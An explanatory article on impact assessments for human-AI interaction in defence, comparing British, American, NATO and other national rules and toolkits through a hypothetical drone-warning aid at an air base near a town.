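# Impact assessments for human interaction with AI systems in defence

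## What an impact assessment of human-AI interaction is

An impact assessment of human-AI interaction is a documented study, started before deployment, of how an AI system may benefit or harm people and what its owners will do about it. Human-AI interaction covers how people direct, interpret, rely on and override an AI system, and how it affects them. In defence, these people range from clerks who use AI to sort job applications to civilians who live near a target. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires such an assessment for its AI projects, and the United States has its own rules.

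Impact assessment was practised before it was applied to AI. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, described it in a 2009 guide as identifying the future consequences of a current or proposed action. The association defines "impact" as the difference between what would happen with the action and without it.

A hypothetical air base near a town plans to install a decision aid that warns of hostile drones. The aid is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. A fair assessment compares the base using the aid with the base as it would run without it, where tired people watching screens also miss drones and raise false alarms. An assessor who counts the aid's errors but never measures how the base performed before the aid was installed cannot tell how much difference it makes.

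### The parts of an assessment

An assessment begins by describing the system and its use: what it takes in, what it shows, who acts on it, and its operating context, meaning the conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. The description also has to list every mode of operation. A mode is a setting that determines how much the system does without a person, such as advising, acting on approval, or acting unless stopped. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's directive on the subject, requires an analysis of the impact in each mode. A drone aid that the base bought as an adviser may also have a mode that starts a countermeasure unless someone stops it, and the two modes pose different risks to the townspeople.

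An operator is a person who uses the system or acts on its output, including the commander who relies on it. An affected party is anyone who bears the system's effects, whether or not they use it, including civilians and the targets of military action. Official usage can blur this distinction. The Ministry of Defence's design rules count even people a system merely affects as "users", so a townsperson who has never heard of the drone aid would be a user of it.

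For each group, the assessors set out the benefits and harms they expect and the evidence for both. The evidence comes from test results, trials with operators, records from similar systems and, where nothing better exists, expert judgement. Weapons are harder to assess because harm to an enemy may be the purpose. The ministry separates harmful effects from intended military effects, but still asks teams to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage. The assessors then list the planned safeguards, such as a second sensor or a rule against firing over houses, and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains when those safeguards work as intended.

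The final step is approval. Under the British scheme, a higher residual risk requires a more senior approver, who can be a minister. The approver needs real alternatives to choose from. US regulations called the analysis of alternatives the "heart" of environmental assessment, and IAIA warns that issuing a report only to satisfy the law is not usually effective. For the air base, the alternatives include adding human observers, using a simpler alarm, and buying nothing.

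### Why the person and the system form one object of study

Suppose the drone-detection aid performs very well when engineers test it on recorded flights. At the base, it shows every alert as the same red box, whether the underlying score was very high or marginal. An operator with enough time checks a doubtful track against the list of known flights and rejects the false alert, but one with only seconds to decide treats it as fact, especially because the aid has been right all month. The base then acts on a false warning, even though the engineers' accuracy figure is correct.

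Experiments support both parts of that story. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made significantly more errors of over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure. It asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's suggestions. Half the patches came with a time limit. The suggestions improved results overall, but wrong suggestions also led participants to abandon correct answers, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it left the mistaken estimates further from the truth. The study covered one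 task in one medical specialty, so the 7% will not transfer to an air base. It does show that an AI system can improve overall results while introducing a new kind of error that an average score hides.

Operators can also make the opposite error and reject correct information from a system. The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The combat system would have passed a test that left out the crew.

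*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together improved results where people alone had been better than the AI, and worsened them where the AI alone had been better. But the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer afterwards. Results in those conditions looked better by about a third of a standard deviation, though the uncertainty range just reaches zero and no study had deliberately varied the feedback. Training with feedback may well help, but a base that seldom sees a real attack will struggle to provide that feedback from experience.

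A human-AI pair also has no mathematical guarantee of matching even its weaker member. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, considers yes-or-no judgements in which each party gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, one in five of the cases it rates at 20% turns out to be a yes. The paper proves that any fixed rule for combining those probabilities into a single answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party.

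A made-up case shows how this can happen. A person and a program each judge 13 vehicles, of which four are military.

| Vehicles | Program's chance of "military" | Person's chance of "military" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 civilian | 20% | 20% |
| 1 civilian | 67% | 67% |
| 2 military | 67% | 20% |
| 2 military | 20% | 67% |

Both are calibrated, because for each of them two of the ten vehicles rated 20% likely to be military are military, as are two of the three rated at 67%. Judging alone, each gets ten of the 13 right. If they instead go with whoever is surer, 80% confidence in "civilian" overrides 67% confidence in "military", so together they miss all four military vehicles and get only eight right. A person who can look out of the window has information that such rules don't use, so the theorem doesn't settle how well teams perform in general. It does show that the pair's performance can't be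 inferred from their two separate scores.

Defence policy requires the pairing to preserve meaningful human control, which is human involvement sufficient for people to direct a system's effects and answer for them. How much involvement is sufficient is disputed. The Ministry of Defence bases its policy on the concept and asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" without fixing an amount. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports on a panel in The Hague where Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross defended the focus on control as an anchor for legal and ethical duties. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, objected that the phrase reduces the question to whether control is present or absent, and implies a person who judges independently of the machine. She said that, in practice, having one hour to decide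 makes for a very different interaction from having five. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think meaningful human control falls short in military settings, and in *Meaningful Human Command* they propose replacing it with the concept in their title.

Klonowska's objection is the one an assessor can act on. The statement that "a human is in the loop" establishes very little, but an assessor can record and check how much time the operator has, what else they can see, and whether they can refuse without penalty.

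### The systems in question

The British directive covers everything from language models in human resources to the algorithms that steer autonomous systems. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools where the risk is low. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military uses and concludes that the single term "AI" does harm, because the faults of one system often do not apply to another.

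A recruitment tool can learn an unfair preference from past hiring and give a low rank to applicants who never use it themselves. In medicine, a tool that sets priorities for treatment affects patients who may be unable to object. Wood and colleagues point out that when an aircraft is lost to a catastrophic failure, its data is often lost too, so maintenance software that learns from surviving records may miss the worst faults. Logistics planning software that learns only from past operations has a similar problem, since an enemy will try to change the conditions. Software that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech may treat a harmless local expression as suspect if it was poorly trained on the dialect.

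More is at stake when AI supports targeting, but the legal form is the same because a person still decides. Maven is an American system that fuses sensor data and helps to identify targets. Before the 2026 war against Iran, it had let a team of twenty match the performance of an Iraq-war targeting cell with over two thousand support staff. During the 2026 war, according to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

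Lavender, an Israeli system, scores individuals on signs such as phone patterns and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. According to early reports, operators approved its suggestions in seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, much of the important human interaction with the system happened when someone set a threshold, before operators saw any names.

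Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without human input at the time, and simple versions have existed for decades. An assessor must therefore study the choices of the people who set the target type, area and duration beforehand.

### Where the method came from

Impact assessments are modelled on American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to attach to major proposals "a detailed statement by the responsible official" on environmental impact, unavoidable harms and alternatives (U.S. Code, 2015). Most countries now have some version of this requirement.

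Privacy impact assessments came next. Clarke (2004) traces them to the 1980s and to two earlier practices, environmental impact statements and the older technology assessment. Human rights impact assessments examine how a project may damage people's enjoyment of their rights and what to do about it. The United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights gave them a framework. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) treats privacy and human rights assessments as the origins of the assessment in the European Union's AI law. Britain added equality impact assessments, which public bodies used to show that they had considered a policy's effects on protected groups before adopting it.

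Algorithmic impact assessment drew directly on the environmental model. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published an influential proposal in 2018, and the international standards body ISO (2025) later issued ISO/IEC 42005, general guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. The Ministry of Defence had already adopted ethical principles in 2022, which it developed with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. One principle requires an assessment of a system's positive and negative effects on humans across the system's whole life (CDEI, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence*, 2022).

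*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from the history of environmental impact assessment that the structure of accountability matters more than the contents of the form. American agencies began to study whether polluting projects burdened disadvantaged communities after growing public concern, lawsuits and an executive order, and litigants could use gaps in an assessment as grounds for challenge. Defence lacks much of this outside pressure, because residents near an air base can hardly contest a classified document. The pressure has to come from inside, but the ethics panel that CDEI helped the ministry create has no formal decision-making power.

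### Four processes that share its evidence

A defence project already produces a good deal of paper about risk. Four existing processes overlap with the impact assessment.

| Process | Question | Owner | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Do argument and evidence show that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting? | The project team and the senior person who holds the safety duty | Benefits, unfairness, and harms that involve no accident |
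| Legal review of new weapons (Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions) | Would international law forbid the weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances? | The state, usually through military lawyers | Lawful harms, and tools that are not weapons, means or methods of warfare |
| Data protection impact assessment | Does the use of personal data put people's rights at high risk, and what would reduce it? | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | Harms that involve no personal data |
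| Technical testing | Does the system meet its requirements in the conditions set for it? | Developers and independent testers | What operators do with the output, unless they take part, and who bears the errors |

The Ministry of Defence tells its organisations to adapt existing processes and avoid duplicates, and the same evidence can be used in more than one assessment. The ministry expects the analysis of function allocation, the division of tasks and decisions between people and the system, to support safety cases and legal reviews as well as the ethical assessment. One well-run trial with operators could provide evidence for all four rows of the table.

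The conclusions of other assessments carry over less well to an impact assessment. Suppose a base's drone-warning aid raises a false alarm most weeks, and the base closes the road into town each time. The safety case still holds because nobody crashes. Lawyers may decide that the aid is not a weapon, it stores no personal data, and the rate of false alarms is within the contract's limit. Only the impact assessment would show that an ambulance had to take a longer route, and only if somebody asked people in the town.

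## What national and allied rules require

A British team buying the drone-warning aid would have to consider the town from the start. Between October 2024 and June 2026, an American team would have had a similar duty, unless the aid counted as part of a weapon. An American team's duties now depend on documents the president ordered in June 2026. NATO has agreed on principles but imposes no such duty, and the European Union's AI law does not cover purely military systems.

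### The British directive

The British rule is JSP 936, the reference number of the Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. A Joint Service Publication is departmental policy and not an Act of Parliament, but it binds ministry staff in every phase of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It has five principles:

- Human-centricity: teams assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
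- Responsibility: identifiable people answer for what the system does, and the means by which they control it are clear.
- Understanding: the people who need to understand the system and its outputs can do so, because its designers planned for it.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge act ahead of time against unexpected bias and harm, including when a system learns, changes or moves to a new use.
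- Reliability: the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Paragraphs 52 to 55 require a team to identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by its development or use, including the targets of military action, and then to assess the possible impact on each group. The effects must be as positive as possible, and the benefits must outweigh the harms.

The wording doesn't make clear whether that balance applies within each group or across all of them. The air base gains a warning of attack. The town may also gain some protection, but it faces the closed roads and, if the aid has a mode that fires, falling debris. If the balance must be positive for the town alone, the assessors need to show that fewer drones reaching the base means less danger in the town. If gains to the base can offset losses to the town, a useful enough military system will nearly always pass.

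The duties apply as soon as anyone identifies a possible use for AI. Under paragraph 86, teams must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the outset of a project, and again when a material change to its scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. Changing the drone aid so that it acts unless stopped, rather than only advising, would clearly require a new assessment. It is harder to decide whether a software update that makes alerts slightly more frequent would require one, and the people who want the update will probably be the first to judge. The ministry asks teams to bring older systems into line with the requirements as far as possible. A team that can't meet a requirement may tailor it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk.

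In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that teams ought to consider and apply as far as they can. Teams must identify the affected groups, analyse function allocation, and involve users in development and testing. Because the ministry counts people affected by a system as users, a literal reading would include townspeople in testing the drone aid. Covering the ministry's human security factors, which range from physical harm to access to food, is only a "should", as is planning for the effects on jobs and skills. Identifying what other sources of information exist when an AI advises an operator is also only a "should", which is odd because an operator with no second source can do little except believe the alert.

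Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is responsible for making sure its AI meets the ethical principles. Each organisation's executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, with evidence that auditors can check.

The ministry acknowledged that it could not yet meet all of the directive's requirements. The cover note calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Teams that fall short are to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Part 2, which will hold the detailed guidance, was unfinished when this version of Part 1 came out in November 2024. Staff had provisional versions of a risk framework, a set of assurance questions and a template for recording what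 a model does. The human factors manual that teams must apply to military equipment did not specifically address AI.

The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026.

### The American framework of 2024

The closest American equivalent was the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the White House issued in October 2024 under President Joe Biden. It covered AI in national security systems across the military and the intelligence agencies, and it sorted uses by risk. It prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights. It classed a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, for example to national security, human rights,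 privacy or safety. Agencies had to presume that some uses were high-impact, such as AI that heavily influences who is classified as a suspected terrorist.

Before using high-impact AI, whether new or already in service, an agency had to complete a risk and impact assessment. The framework listed what should go into it:

- the purpose and the expected benefit, with metrics or qualitative analysis, and a showing that AI suits the task better than the alternatives
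- the potential risks, the ways the AI could fail, and any extra measures to reduce those risks
- the quality of the data, including where they came from, whether they cover the inputs the system will meet in the real world, and how the agency will measure and limit errors.

If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks, the agency was not to use the AI. The assessment was one of several minimum practices. Agencies also had to test the system in a realistic context, train operators on how it was likely to fail, and develop processes to guard against over-reliance. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system for its planned use.

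The drone-warning aid would probably have counted as high-impact, although drone warnings were not among the framework's examples. A commander who closes a road or opens fire mainly because of an alert is using that alert as a principal basis for action, and people's safety is at stake.

A separate category covered AI that affects service members, civilian staff and people with a job offer. AI fell into this category if it was a "significant" basis for a decision with legal or similarly weighty effects, a lower threshold than the "principal" basis required elsewhere. AI used for hiring, promotion, dismissal or medical diagnosis was covered automatically. In addition to following the other practices, agencies had to consult the workforce where appropriate, tell individuals when AI had informed an adverse decision about them, and offer a human review where practicable. The minimum practices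 did not require such notice for anyone outside the workforce, such as a family living near a target.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a required practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that compliance would increase certain risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers each year, but not the reasons for them.

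### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to a separate Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Garamone (2023) reported for the department, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that a January 2023 revision left the directive's core unchanged.

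The main requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, generally also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive requires testing and legal review, but it does not require a list of affected groups with an assessment of each.

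The 2023 directive waives the senior review for operator-supervised weapons that engage only equipment when defending a crewed installation against sudden or massed attack. A system that shoots down drones over the air base could well qualify. Under the 2024 rules, an American base would probably have had to do an impact assessment for an aid that only gave warnings. If it bought the same aid with a mode that fires unless someone stops it, the weapons directive would have applied, perhaps without the senior review. The base could then have had less duty to study the effects on the town, even though this mode would put it in more danger.

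It is also hard to distinguish a weapon from the software that supplies it with information. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) attributes a critical gap to the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a wider definition, under which the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would itself be a weapon system. Depending on the drafting, that could move some decision-support systems out of the general rules and into the weapons directive. This would help the people those systems affect only if the directive also required an assessment of the effects on them.

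### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 and "associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but the framework is the most obvious example of such guidance, because the Biden White House wrote it to carry out the rescinded memorandum.

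Trump ordered two replacements within 90 days, by 3 September. The defence secretary, whom the memorandum calls the Secretary of War, was to update Directive 3000.09 and then review it every year. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the weapons directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to the debate over military AI. It remains unconfirmed whether either replacement has been issued. A classified annex was due at the same time, so some of the details may never be public.

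The governance policy could restore much of the 2024 impact assessment duty if its drafters copied the requirement for civilian agencies. The White House told them to stay as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other federal systems, and gave the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 as an example. That memorandum, from April 2025, requires civilian agencies to complete an impact assessment for high-impact AI.

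Until such a policy applies, the assessor must rely on the text of NSPM-11, which still requires testing, legal compliance and accountability of commanders. The privacy protections it names cover American citizens. It mentions civilians in general only in the opening, where the White House credits AI with enabling precise operations that minimise harm to them. If the air base were overseas, the law of war would still protect the townspeople, but the memorandum would not require anyone to record how the drone aid affects their roads.

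The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may be able to block or alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An assessor who had counted a supplier's usage limits as a safeguard would have to stop counting them and estimate the residual risk again.

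### Speed against assessment

According to the White House, previous administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors fielded their own systems with little regard for human oversight. In a January 2026 speech quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

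The logic of impact assessment gives this argument some support, because delaying a useful system also has an impact. If the drone aid is good, then during a year of paperwork the base will miss some drones that it would have caught with the aid.

The memorandum gives no figure for the delay. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counts 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. So adoption went ahead under the old rules, though a count can't show how much faster it would have gone without them. In its 2022 plan for responsible AI, the Pentagon took the opposite view, that the approach speeds adoption because people use what they trust. The British ministry still argues much the same. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a new strategy under which, according to GAO, responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that may limit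 lawful military applications. This nearly reverses the term's earlier meaning, which described limits the department placed on itself.

Critics of the faster approach worry most about the operator's time, and at a hearing in Washington on 16 September they warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some members of Congress want legal limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recorded the committee's approval, which does not make the rules law.

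The audit office has better evidence than either side on what project teams do. It surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, about six tenets of responsible AI from the department's 2021 memo. NPR reported that most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. But four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use. The sample was small, at ten projects out of 378, and some were at an early stage.

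The staffing figures don't depend on the survey sample. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had authority to hire ten people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction. Such a small staff, working from a memo, is unlikely to have created undue bureaucracy. The survey shows what happens to voluntary rules when few staff are assigned to support them, but it can't show whether the stricter framework of 2024 slowed anyone down.

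The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a cross-departmental team on AI models and to produce a standard framework for assessing them by June 2027. The framework covers the models' performance, testing and security. It could help show that the air base's drone software is sound, but the base would still need to run its own trials with operators.

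### Allies and the European Union

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. The Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and they mostly are. But NATO's list has no counterpart to human-centricity, the British principle behind the duty to assess effects on people. An ally could therefore follow all six principles without identifying the people its systems affect, such as those living near a base. A NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the British directive came out. How far NATO's rules address effects on people will depend largely on whether that standard covers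 affected parties.

British rules are also stricter about foreign AI used by British forces than about British AI used by other countries. When British forces use foreign AI, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI with a partner or exports it, the officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be in line with that policy. The check is therefore compulsory for a drone aid that a British base imports, but only recommended when Britain sells the same aid to an ally whose base is next to a town.

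Australia, Canada and the Netherlands all have assessment methods, but the government-wide ones were designed for civil administration. Australian defence scientists published a method for ethical AI in 2021, with a checklist and a risk matrix for project teams. It is a technical report, not departmental policy, and the Australian government's general AI policy of 2024 excludes the defence portfolio. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The rule exempts national security systems, and it would not cover a drone warning in any case, because a warning is not an administrative decision. The Dutch interior ministry commissioned a human rights assessment for algorithms, published in 2021, with questions for public bodies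 about purpose, data and rights. A defence team could easily use it for a recruitment tool, but for the drone aid the team would have to add most of the military questions itself.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry lent its drone aid to the police or a civil airport, that use would bring the aid within the Act, even if it was developed for the military. People living near a civil airport could then have different protection from people living near a military airfield that uses the same software.

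The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Binding or voluntary | Trigger | People covered | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: JSP 936 Part 1 | Binding on ministry staff, with many "should" clauses | Any defence project that uses AI, at the outset and after material change | Everyone who interacts with the system or bears its effects, including targets | Version of November 2024; review due November 2026 |
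| US: national security framework, 2024 | Binding on agencies, with waivers | High-impact AI, or AI that affects personnel | People at risk from high-impact uses; extra safeguards for personnel | Rescinded June 2026, as guidance under the Biden memorandum |
| US: Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the Pentagon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators; others through the law of war | 2023 version; update due 3 September 2026, publication unconfirmed |
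| US: governance policy under NSPM-11 | Binding on agencies once issued | AI in national security systems | Depends on the text | Due 3 September 2026, publication unconfirmed |
| US: responsible AI tenets, 2021 | Voluntary in practice | Pentagon AI projects | No fixed list | Partly followed; strategy of January 2026 changed the emphasis |
| US: defence authorisation act, 2026 | Binding on the Pentagon | AI models the Pentagon uses | None named; the subject is the model | Framework due June 2027 |
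| NATO: principles of responsible use | Political commitment | Allied military AI | No duty to list groups | Adopted 2021 |
| Australia: method for ethical AI in defence | Voluntary | A project team's choice | Depends on the project | Technical report of 2021 |
| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Binding on federal departments | Automated administrative decisions, except in national security systems | People subject to the decision | In force since 2019 |
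| Netherlands: human rights and algorithms assessment | Guidance | A public body's plan to use an algorithm | People whose rights it may affect | Published 2021 |
| EU: AI Act | Binding law | AI uses in the Act's scope, but not exclusively military ones | People affected by civil uses | In force, with duties phasing in |

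## Describing the system and identifying everyone it affects

Whichever of these rules applies, assessors begin by describing the system and listing the people it may affect. Testers rarely look for harm to unlisted groups, so omissions at this stage usually go uncorrected.

### The drone-warning aid

A description of the air base's aid would include figures like these, which are illustrative. The base's sensors track 1,000 objects a month, of which 20 are hostile drones. The rest are birds, hobby drones, light aircraft and friendly machines. The aid flags 95% of the hostile objects and 4% of the others.

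In an average month, the aid flags 19 hostile drones, misses one, and flags about 39 harmless objects (4% of 980). Only about one alert in three is for a hostile drone, although the supplier can truthfully advertise that the aid catches 95% of them.

The aid has three modes:

- Advise: the aid shows an alert, and people decide whether to check it, close the road into town or open fire.
- Act on approval: the aid prepares to fire at the object, and fires only if the operator approves.
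- Act unless stopped: the aid announces that it will fire, and does so after a short countdown unless the operator stops it.

In the first mode, the operator filters the alerts. Even if operators rejected nine in ten false alerts, the base would still close the road unnecessarily about once a week.

### The British toolkit and its five questions

A British team would start with an ethical risk toolkit from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. The toolkit belongs to Part 2 of JSP 936, which Dstl's *Supporting Resources* confirms is not currently public. Public knowledge of the toolkit comes mostly from minutes of the ministry's ethics panel and training cards that a King's College London team made for Dstl. Dstl was still refining the toolkit when the panel heard about it in September 2024, so details may have changed.

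According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, the toolkit has two stages. Stage 1 is a quick triage of the benefits, ethical risks and possible safeguards. A team whose project scores medium or higher goes on to stage 2, where it consults specialists and stakeholders to understand the risks better and reduce them. High or very high risks require senior approval, with support from ethics experts. The team keeps a log of the risks, intended benefits and safeguards.

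The triage rests on five questions, which Dstl's *The UK's AI Principles*, one of the training cards, sets out in full:

1. **What are you trying to achieve?** The team states the purpose, whether the AI adds to or replaces an existing capability, and which human decisions it replaces, supports or informs. The drone aid informs the decision to fire in its first mode and largely replaces it in its last.
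2. **Why are you using AI?** The team compares AI with other approaches, including the current one.
3. **Who might be affected, and how?** The answer covers direct and indirect effects, good and bad, intended and unintended, from the first research to delivery.
4. **Where will people use it?** For a military system, this means the physical environment, the missions, the wider workflow, connected systems, the users and the time pressure on them.
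5. **How might it fail, and with what consequences?** The team considers human and technical failures, misuse, and the effect of not using the system. Base security might misuse the drone aid to track a journalist's camera drone. Operators might also mute it after a month of false alerts, and then the base would have paid for a warning it doesn't get.

A team need not answer every question at once. Unanswered questions show where it needs help, and it records its answers in an evidence log throughout the project. Dstl also tells teams to consider the ethical risks of the activity itself before considering what AI adds, so road closures that the guards would have ordered anyway aren't attributed to the aid.

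Three other products support the five questions. A stakeholder identification tool helps the team decide whom to include and how to approach them. One-page question sheets cover each of the ministry's five ethical principles, list the main requirements and link to official policy. A library of past cases shows which concerns arose in similar projects and which safeguards the ministry thought appropriate.

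The library should save the most time on urgent projects, where teams are most tempted to skip the exercise. Dstl warns against this on its card: "Doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage." But copying an old case also copies its omissions. If the nearest match is a drone aid at a desert base with no neighbours, its list of concerns will be accurate for that base but will omit the residents of a town near the new site.

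How well teams use the toolkit is hard to judge from outside. Panel members wanted to know who would keep the risk log up to date and where the ministry would find the necessary expertise. A year later, officials named a shortage of suitably qualified people as the most significant challenge in the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They also reported that practice varied between defence organisations, and considered this variation appropriate to the risks each one held. The report gives no count of completed assessments.

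### SHIELD, the American counterpart

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) built a longer and more technical equivalent. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* centres on an assessment called SHIELD, after its six activities:

- **Set foundations:** find the laws, policies and ethical rules that apply, along with potential harms and opportunities, and turn them into a list of "statements of concern".
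- **Hone operationalizations:** decide how to measure each concern.
- **Improve and innovate:** reduce the problems, and look for improvements beyond the minimum.
- **Evaluate progress:** measure whether the changes worked.
- **Log for traceability:** check the records and share the lessons.
- **Detect via continuous monitoring:** watch for declining performance in use.

These activities run through seven stages of a project, from intake to use. A statement of concern can be a sentence or two, with an estimate of impact and likelihood. One for the drone aid might be "False alerts may close the town road and delay ambulances." Because the statement stays on the list throughout the project, somebody has to measure the delay, try to reduce it and check it again after deployment.

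CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* puts many of its impact questions at the start of the life cycle. It asks teams to identify everyone with a stake, including people two or three steps removed from the system. Its harm questions cover privacy, human rights, physical and psychological injury, vulnerable groups, property, unfair bias and the environment. They also cover what happens to deterrence and self-defence if the system doesn't exist, which resembles the British question about non-use. CDAO wants risk assessments to extend well beyond the military operation to society, allies and unintended uses.

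One of the tools, the stakeholder map, works against that breadth. CDAO tells teams to map stakeholders by their interest and influence, and to manage them to "promote project success". A patient waiting for an ambulance in the town has almost no influence on an air base, so that patient would rank far below a general who will never hear the alarm. The map is useful for deciding whom to brief, but to decide whose harm to study, a team would do better to replace influence with the severity of the possible effect.

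The toolkit is voluntary, and CDAO states that it has no legal or policy authority of its own. Some questions are labelled "gate", meaning the team should settle them before the next stage, but the toolkit gives nobody the power to stop a team that moves on without doing so. The toolkit has more force in weapons projects, because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires them to show plans for consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles, and CDAO suggests that completed toolkit records could serve as evidence.

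CDAO also planned templates for impact and harm analysis. It brought in the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute's kickoff slides, *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023), scheduled the finished templates for October 2024. The templates were to cover benefits and risks to the department, users, other affected people and society. But the slides excluded "very high risk implementations of AI" without defining the term. A drone aid that fires unless someone stops it could easily fall into that category, so the templates might have covered only its safer modes.

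### Whether SHIELD is still in use

The Pentagon still offered the toolkit in August 2026, under a new name. Its use since then is unconfirmed.

Matthew Johnson, then the department's chief of responsible AI, presented it as a working tool in September 2025. His slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, show filters that select the relevant questions for each team member, and a short version for rapid deployment. In February 2026 CDAO still offered the Responsible AI Toolkit. By August the office had renamed it the AI Assurance Toolkit and removed the phrase "ethical considerations" from the description, though the office still promised alignment with the department's ethical principles. The new description doesn't mention SHIELD. CDAO's *AI Assurance* page contained only the words "Coming Soon".

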